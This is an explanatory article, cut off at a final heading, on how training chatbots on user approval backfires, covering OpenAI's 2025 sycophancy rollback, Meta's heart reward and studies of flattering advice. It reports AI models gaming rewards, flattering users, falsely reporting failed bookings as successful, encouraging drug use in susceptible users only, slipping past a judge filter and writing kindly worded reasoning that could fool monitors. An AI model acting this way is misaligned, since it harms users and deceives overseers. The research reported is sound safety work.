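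P[Love] remained a good predictor of hearts even after the model had trained on it. The average score rose by 18% and 33%, which is within the margins of error of the live results. But because of what people give hearts for, the answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness fell. On this kind of reward model's scale, a gap of 0.25 means the reward model would prefer the original version's answer in roughly 56% of comparisons, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%.

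People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The version with the highest weight began to say goodbye for no reason, which Han and colleagues call reward hacking. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it kept answering with variations on "Bye! Take care". The researchers saw no such repetition at the lower weight, although "bye" had already become almost three times as common. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

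This is partly an attribution error. A heart on the last message may be thanks for the whole conversation, but the reward model attributes it to the farewell. Chai's 2023 label had the opposite fault of favouring a chatbot that delayed the goodbye, and neither label recorded whether the conversation was useful.

People also rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the reward model's training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to offset the bias against refusals.

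### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

At the time, ChatGPT ran by default on a model called GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI begins to release an update to GPT-4o and finishes the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** The company concludes that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night, it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
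- **Monday 28 April:** It begins to restore an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** Chief executive Sam Altman announces that free users have the earlier version back and that paying users should follow later that day, according to Fortune.
- **Friday 2 May:** OpenAI publishes its longer explanation.

According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, *The New York Times*).

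OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, including ones for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes that the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

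OpenAI didn't publish the weights or the result of retraining the model without the new reward, so outsiders can't check this explanation. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was, because a few days earlier OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models. It blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

### How small additions can outvote the main reward

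An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can combine. ChatGPT has two possible answers to the question about the café. The frank one warns that few people would pay for soggy cereal, and the flattering one praises the idea. The developers add a reward for thumbs-ups and another for fitting what the model remembers about the user, each with a weight of 0.4:

total = main reward + 0.4 × thumbs reward + 0.4 × personal-fit reward

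(OpenAI has not said that it rewards personal fit. This term stands in for the other changes in the update.)

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Personal-fit reward | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| **Total, main reward only** | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| **Total, main and thumbs** | **1.00** | 0.92 |
| **Total, main and personal fit** | **0.96** | 0.90 |
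| **Total, all three** | 1.16 | **1.22** |

The frank answer still wins with either addition alone, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem. The flattering answer wins when both are added, because their combined lead of 0.26 for it is larger than the main reward's lead of 0.20 for the frank answer, even though the main reward's weight is still 1. If the training method learns from the highest-scoring answer, as Meta's did, a lead of 0.06 has the same effect as a lead of 0.60.

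The developers could raise the weight on the main reward. Any weight above 1.3 makes the frank answer score highest again here, but a question on which people enjoy flattery more would need a higher weight. For Meta's goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest a more robust remedy, rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. In the café example, the developers could require a main reward of at least 0.70, which would rule out the flattering answer however many thumbs-ups it got. This works only if flattery lowers the main reward, and a subtle compliment might not lower it enough.

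A reward can also affect answers it was never meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces later models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. Mentioning goblins is mostly harmless, but a reward for warmth towards lonely people could spread in the same way to answers about medicines or money.

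### Why the tests looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline tests, in which a model answers prepared questions without any users. The April update generally did well on these tests. However, none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, even though its guidelines for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

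OpenAI's engineers narrowed many versions of the update down to a handful, which the company then A/B tested on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Like Cursor's A/B test, these tests were a poor check on the reward because they measured thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, choices between two answers, and usage, which are similar to the reactions the reward was based on. People also judge one answer at a time, and a compliment may please them until they notice that ChatGPT praises everything. This may help explain why the update did well in testing but drew complaints within days of release. But the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so the average user may have still liked the update.

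A/B tests are also bad at detecting rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a test gives a new version to 100,000 people and keeps another 100,000 on the old one. About 70 people on the old version would show these signs. If the new version raised that number by a quarter, to about 88, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance and would hardly affect the average rating. OpenAI also wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress at the time, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though not all were linked to the April update.

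The clearest warning came from people who had talked to the model. OpenAI says some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees say the team set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts say the company released the update because its metrics were good, a decision OpenAI has since called wrong.

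### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model early and would announce even small updates. These changes mostly concern how the company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI also said it would revise how it used feedback and give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings.

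The rollback solved only part of the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March because an older one would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the March version was also sycophantic, and Altman had complained about the "last couple of" updates. If the March version already flattered people, the reward added in April can't fully explain the sycophancy.

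In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It also said that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The April tests are a reason to doubt this, since HH had done better on daily return. So measuring over a longer period isn't enough unless the company also measures something other than approval.

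Commercial pressure continued in October 2025, when an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Soon afterwards, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in another memo. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann interprets this as a plan to increase engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy, but the phrase could also mean using reactions to find faults. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* are no more specific, describing the 2026 model GPT-5.3 Instant as directly reflecting user feedback on matters such as tone.

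OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that by October, OpenAI said GPT-5 had cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, and outside researchers had also found later models safer. People had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. A company can evidently make a chatbot less sycophantic while still paying attention to users' reactions, but OpenAI hasn't published how much those reactions now count in training.

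### Is it safe to train on thumbs?

OpenAI defends the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible, since few people bother to rate an answer, and a wrong date or broken code gives them a reason to. In Meta's data, people who gave more thumbs-downs were also less likely to come back.

Critics consider training on thumbs-up data risky in itself. People give a thumbs-up based on their first impression of an answer, before they have followed the advice or checked the facts, so training a model to earn more of them rewards it for pleasing people. Meta's experiment supports this criticism, since putting more weight on hearts made the model more cheerful and less helpful. The LMSYS chat logs also support it, since users often praised a chatbot for breaking its safety rules.

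Both sides can be right, because a signal can be accurate on average and still be wrong in the cases that matter most for sycophancy. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 thumbs-downs mark real faults and the other 50 come from people who disliked hearing that they were wrong. These thumbs-downs would give staff an excellent list of answers to inspect, but using them as a reward would also penalize the model for contradicting people. A user with a false belief may give a correct answer a thumbs-down, but has no reason to object to an answer that agrees with them.

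This suggests treating a thumbs-down as a bug report, which staff or a separate fact-checking model would confirm before anyone trained on it. This takes more work than training on the clicks directly, and it misses every error that users like. A company could also keep thumbs-ups out of training and use them only to compare finished versions of a model. But choosing the version that users like best, much as Chai's app chose among single responses, would still give the most flattering one an advantage.

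## When people approve of advice that serves them badly

Training on users' ratings assumes that the answers people like are mostly the ones that help them. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 gave reason to doubt this, but it didn't show what flattery does to the people who enjoy it. Researchers have since studied its effects mainly in advice about personal conflicts, where a chatbot can please someone just by taking their side.

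### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with human judgements. The models included GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For each model, the researchers calculated

endorsement rate = answers that affirm the user's action ÷ answers that either affirm or reject it

Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where readers had voted against the poster. On average, the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. The human rate is 0% because of how the posts were selected, so the 51% doesn't measure how much more lenient a model is than a typical reader.

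In a second comparison, using 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. The models also affirmed 47% of harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

Newer models may do better. Anthropic studied conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage from the study quoted by Willison (2026). After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often on that subject as Opus 4.6. We can't compare these figures with the 51% because the conversations were not limited to people in the wrong.

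### What agreement did to people in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 American adults to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot affirmed what the person had done, and the other disapproved. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined they had written a Reddit post that readers had judged wrong, and read one affirming or disapproving reply. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation, in points on a seven-point scale.

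| | Real conflict, live chat | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 | +2.07 | +1.55 |
| Willingness to repair | −0.49 | −1.34 | −1.04 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.46 | +0.64 | +0.90 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.61 | +0.83 | +0.96 |

In the live chats, people who got affirmation felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproval. They also trusted the chatbot more, so a company that trained on ratings or return visits would have favoured the version that made people less ready to apologise.

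The affirming answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers recruited 2,800 people for a similar experiment and warned some of them that the chatbot was sycophantic. The warning changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its effect on them, so a critical rating doesn't mean the advice had no influence.

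It is harder to say how much harm the affirmation did. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The Reddit scenarios avoid this problem, but participants only imagined being in them. Cheng and colleagues also did not include a neutral chatbot because, they explain, people often took neutral answers as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves.

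In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. A second model call removed affirming phrases from the neutral chatbot's answers. The affirming chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, and they found it more helpful and were more inclined to follow its advice. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social contacts in real life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and their emotional well-being was no better.

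In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot, although the two teams measured different things. So the evidence that people overrate affirming advice is stronger than the evidence that one affirming conversation does much damage.

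### Do the ratings used in training favour agreement?

Researchers had already looked for this bias in training data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 preference pairs in which hired workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or fitted the user's views better. The researchers then predicted the workers' choices with

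P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices, and σ turns the total into a probability. If two answers differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.24, the one with more of it wins 56% of the time instead of 50%. This was about the largest effect of any single feature. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, but people also favoured truthful answers.

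Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. A reward model can therefore penalize a true answer partly because it is too short to be persuasive.

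Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each answer agreed with them. They used three datasets: the Anthropic data that the 2023 study used, votes by users of the Chatbot Arena site, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. The figures below show how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

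| Users' claims | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless. The worrying figure is the 23.4% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like the thumbs-ups that chat apps collect.

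But most sycophancy may start before a model is trained on preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. The models were already sycophantic after learning to imitate example answers. Training on preferences then increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A company that stopped using ratings would probably still need to correct its model's sycophancy.

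### How people rated risky conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied people seeking advice from Claude in everyday use rather than in experiments. Software classified 1.5 million conversations by three risks: that users would come to believe something false, hand moral judgements over to Claude, or let it make personal decisions for them, such as what to write to a partner. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

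The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated and compared the share of thumbs-ups with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that the harm had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements handed over | Above average | Well below average |
| Personal decisions handed over | Above average | Well below average |

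The last two ratings are low because the signs of harm often included regret. Some people sent a message Claude wrote, then came back and told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted a conspiracy theory, by contrast, mostly went on believing it and had no reason to complain. Waiting before asking for a rating therefore helps only if people find out the advice was bad.

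These figures don't prove that people liked the risky answers themselves. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody rated a safer answer to the same request. People who confide in Claude may also give higher ratings in general. The pattern held across all subject areas, though, so it doesn't arise only because people rate conversations about relationships more highly than those about software.

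Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to bring out these risks. Its choices were about as risky as the average answer, so it didn't show the users' apparent preference for risky answers, but it didn't reduce the risk much either.

### Rating advice after its consequences

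*Hindsight feedback* asks people to judge advice once they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shop assistant. In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. The customer can't see the specifications and has to ask. With invented ratings from 1 to 5:

| Assistant's answer | Customer's decision | Rating straight away | Rating after delivery | Benefit |
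|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Options A and C have 8K" | Buys A | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| "None of these has 8K" | Buys nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The benefit column uses the paper's measure. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable option was available for $800 scores 0.8.

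If these two answers form a preference pair, the false one is labeled better when customers rate immediately, and the honest one is labeled better when they rate after delivery. Immediate ratings depend on customers' expectations, which the assistant can raise by making false promises, while later ratings depend on what customers got.

Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of shopping advice to avoid making real customers buy the wrong television. A language model played the customer and chose what to buy. It then found out whether the product met its requirement, and compared the service with that of another assistant. The researchers used these comparisons to train the shop assistant. In the version trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average benefit fell below zero, meaning that the simulated customers would, on average, have been better off buying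 nothing.

They then had 200 people shop in ten scenarios, using an assistant trained in one of the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight away (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two assistants. Higher immediate ratings went with greater benefit for the assistant trained on hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings. Approval, like engagement, may therefore stop being a useful guide to benefit once a company trains a model to get approval.

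### How good does the simulation have to be?

Suppose the simulation correctly reports that television A lacks 8K with probability q, and otherwise reports that it has it. With the ratings above, the false answer then gets an average rating after delivery of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

The honest answer gets 3, which is higher than the false answer's average only if q is above 0.5. If q is 0.8, the false answer averages 1.8 and training discourages it, but if q is 0.4, it averages 3.4 and training encourages the lie again.

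Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to raise false hopes, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. Developers can keep the errors independent by withholding the conversation from the simulation. But as the calculation shows, a simulation that is usually wrong can still reward bad advice.

Checking a television against a list of features is easy. Suppose instead that a woman who insulted her sister at a wedding asks whether she needs to apologise. The simulation would have to predict the sister's reaction from the woman's account alone, and it may predict that the sister will get over it, as the woman hopes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

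Simulated hindsight has one advantage over waiting. Someone who has adopted a conspiracy theory may never find out that it is false, but a simulation can show the person rating the advice that the theory is false. This requires a reliable source of facts, and the person has to believe what the simulation shows.

### Where first impressions work better

The case against using immediate approval as a reward is strongest for advice on personal conflicts, where people want to be in the right and may never learn what a different answer would have led to. Many coding errors soon show, though hidden security flaws may not. In the Claude conversations, the three risks were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health, not technical work. The health trials avoided the problem by measuring behaviour instead of approval.

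People also don't accept all advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which they were less likely to adopt moral advice from an AI if it was badly justified. Most of the experiments on affirming chatbots lasted one conversation, and the longest lasted three weeks. The participants were American, and people in other cultures may respond differently to open disagreement. We don't know whether the small effects Ibrahim and colleagues found would grow over years or fade as people got used to the chatbot.

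### Should a chatbot overrule what people prefer?

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should aim for people's long-term well-being instead of their immediate satisfaction. But someone has to decide what is good for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares the choice between satisfaction and well-being to the one between political delegates, who do what voters ask, and trustees, who do what they think is best for voters. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who would have the right to define a good life for users: the users themselves, their communities, AI companies or democratic institutions.

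People have good reasons to prefer a delegate. The woman at the wedding knows her sister and their history better than a chatbot that has read a few paragraphs. She may also want comfort more than advice. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was the most useful, so many seem to have known what they were choosing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings in the Claude data could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also warn that an AI that replaces people's values with its own can disempower them, however good its intentions.

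This argument is convincing when people know what they are getting. The customer wanted an 8K television and gave a high rating only because she thought she was getting one, so the argument doesn't justify rewarding the shop assistant's lie. Hindsight feedback respects her preferences better than an immediate rating does, since she is still the judge but now knows the facts.

The chatbot could describe how the insult may have felt to the sister and leave the decision to the user. It can stay friendly while doing this. Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies and found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

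## Manipulation learned from simulated users

People often give high ratings to advice that serves them badly. Letting a chatbot learn from such ratings by experimenting on people with addictions or gambling debts would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to earn thumbs-ups from simulated users. The models learned to encourage drug use, to report failed bookings as successes, and to give their worst advice only to the users who would reward it.

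### Training on simulated thumbs

Most of the experiments used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to users in thousands of situations it has not met before.
2. A second language model plays each user and rates the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10.
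3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. Training ignores the rest.
4. Training makes the answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. The next round starts with the updated chatbot.

The rating is an average of the numbers the simulated user might give, weighted by probability. If the second model puts a probability of 70% on an 8 and 30% on a 6, the answer gets 7.4. The researchers worked out the thumbs from these ratings because real users give a thumb only now and then, and the simulated users were very bad at imitating this.

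For the fourth step, they used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which resembles the DPO method in Meta's RLHI but learns from single rated answers instead of preference pairs. Earlier trials with a method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the harm doesn't seem to be specific to KTO.

The thumbs depend on how conversations compare with others in the same round, so a sixteenth of them get a thumbs-up even if all are harmless. Training can therefore pick up very slight differences in what users like. This later helped to defeat one of the defences.

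### What the chatbot learned in four settings

| Setting | What happens | Opening situations | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or theft | 76,800 | To encourage it |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, table or room, and the booking tool fails | 12,800 | To hide the failure or put the user off booking |
| Risky acts | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 25,600 | To play down the dangers |
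| Politics | A user's question reveals their political views | 12,800 | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In the first experiments, all the simulated users gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit. Before training, Llama almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky acts and its tendency to agree with people about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

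In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, said she was "just borrowing" against her future winnings, and advised her how to keep anyone from noticing.

In the booking setting, only the chatbot could see the error message, and users tended to give low ratings if it mentioned the error. It learned to avoid low ratings by claiming that the booking had succeeded, continuing to ask for details as if nothing had happened, or suggesting that the trip might not be a good idea. It told one couple that their anniversary dinner was booked when the restaurant's reservation system was down. They would have found out only when they arrived, long after giving a thumbs-up.

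Simulated users in the risky-acts setting reported back on what they had done. One, a transplant patient, asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The chatbot said one dose probably wouldn't make much difference. The patient then stopped taking the medicine and felt wonderful, and this good mood raised the later ratings. Simulated users took the harmful step far more often after training than before.

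The harm also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters. Some of the behaviour carried over between settings. For example, a chatbot trained only on advice about risky acts consistently lied about bookings.

### Singling out 2% of users

Users in the booking setting can't see the error message, so the chatbot can fool any of them. In the therapy setting, however, many people who want to quit smoking would be annoyed by a chatbot that told them to keep smoking. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of their harmful plans, and the others did so when it gave sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which described susceptible users as easily convinced or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

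Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while treating the other 98% properly. The researchers showed this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. The versions differed only in the character notes, which made him either independent or suggestible. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the suggestible Mateo that his staff and family were weak and that he should yell at them more often.

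A weighted sum shows why training leads to this. The average rating is

0.02 × rating from susceptible users + 0.98 × rating from other users

With invented ratings, the three possible policies score as follows:

| Policy | Susceptible users | Other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

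If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, encouraging everyone would sharply lower its average reward, so the other 98% of users would protect the susceptible 2%. Once it can tell them apart, it can encourage only the susceptible users, gaining six points with each and losing nothing with anyone else.

Being rare protects susceptible users only if the agent's clues about who they are are weak. If q is the chance that a given user is susceptible, encouragement earns an average reward of 9q + 2(1 − q) and sound advice earns 3q + 8(1 − q), so encouragement earns more only if q is above 50%. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are susceptible, and a phrase in the notes appears for 90% of them and 1% of the others. The phrase then appears for 180 susceptible users and 98 others, so a user with the phrase has a 65% chance of being susceptible, and encouragement earns more. If the phrase appears for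 5% of the others, the chance is only 27%, and sound advice earns more.

The chatbot can learn to target susceptible users from clues that don't describe a weakness. In tests where half of the users were susceptible, the researchers replaced the notes on character with hints about favourite colours, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster. It made more mistakes when the opening situations were identical and it had to judge from the conversation itself. In that case, 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, as were 20% of those with the others.

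The researchers' blog post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which shares its title with their paper, argues that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share, because a model needs only enough examples to learn the pattern. In their results, the share made almost no difference to how badly the chatbot treated susceptible users. If this holds for real products, a larger service offers less protection, since 2% of a million conversations is 20,000 examples.

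### Why ordinary tests miss it

If the chatbot harms every susceptible user and nobody else, its average rate of harm is 2%. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user. Public benchmarks are even less likely to reveal the harm, because their prompts don't include the notes that trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In the toxicity test, a model completes each of 400 sentences 25 times. Before training, Llama produced at least one toxic completion for 12% of the sentences. After therapy training in which 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the figure was 10%. The sycophancy scores hardly changed either.

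A better test would send the same message with different notes about the user and compare the answers. A reader who suggested something similar under the blog post was told that a company could afford to run tests with every user's stored notes from time to time, and would probably catch some of the harm. But the tests would need to include the right clue, and nobody looking for signs of gullibility would think to try favourite colours.

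### Safety data and a judge

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harm slightly in some settings but did little for therapy talk, even when the examples made up to three-quarters of the data. The safety examples did improve the benchmark scores. In the toxicity test, the chatbot trained on therapy talk with safety data produced toxic completions for only 4% of the sentences, a third of the original rate. A company relying on that test would have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked.

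Their second defence was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a simple instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. These often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the bad examples were not additive when the two were combined.

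The judge failed in two ways. In therapy talk and politics, it recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned the behaviour from the ones that were left. Suppose the judge removes everything above 2 on the harm scale. Susceptible users may still prefer answers at 1.8 to answers at 1.2, and give the milder ones a thumbs-down. The next version of the chatbot then begins to write answers at 3 or 4. In therapy talk, the judge ended up removing almost all the conversations, and the chatbot was still harmful.

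So removing every harmful example from training data may not be enough if people consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable answers. The judge could still be useful in these two settings if a company used it to block answers before users saw them.

In the booking and risky-acts settings, the judge often didn't recognise the harm. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding an error was deceptive. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered people away from booking. When a user wanted a pass for a film festival, it said that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This is harder to detect than a lie, because the user never learns that the tool failed and may even be grateful for the advice.

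In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the imperfect ratings still reward manipulation and so it reappears in another form. An alternative is to give the chatbot less information about the people rating it. Williams and colleagues note that a model normally knows nothing about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most of them share. A company that trains on users' ratings could similarly leave out its stored notes about them. That would make personalisation worse, and it wouldn't prevent the false booking claims, which work on everyone.

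### Reasoning that justifies the harm

The researchers also took a chatbot trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were susceptible, and asked it to write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before it answered. The reasoning nearly always supported the advice that training had rewarded, even though the training had never included written reasoning.

In one case, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days was afraid he would lose his job because he was exhausted. When the notes made him seem dependent on the chatbot, the scratchpad presented the drug as the way to help him feel worthy and keep his job, and included a plan not to mention its dangers. When the notes made him seem open to other ways of handling stress, the scratchpad warned of a relapse. In another test, thousands of doctors were certain that the drug would kill the user, but the chatbot's reasoning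 was that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, after the human habit of finding arguments for what we already want to do. It could mislead a company that monitors a model's reasoning for bad intentions, because the written motive for harmful advice is usually kind. The reasoning is weaker evidence of what the model intends, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. The researchers also used what they call a very extreme prompt, which told the chatbot to keep questioning its motives until it reached the root of them.

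### Was the feedback built to be exploited?

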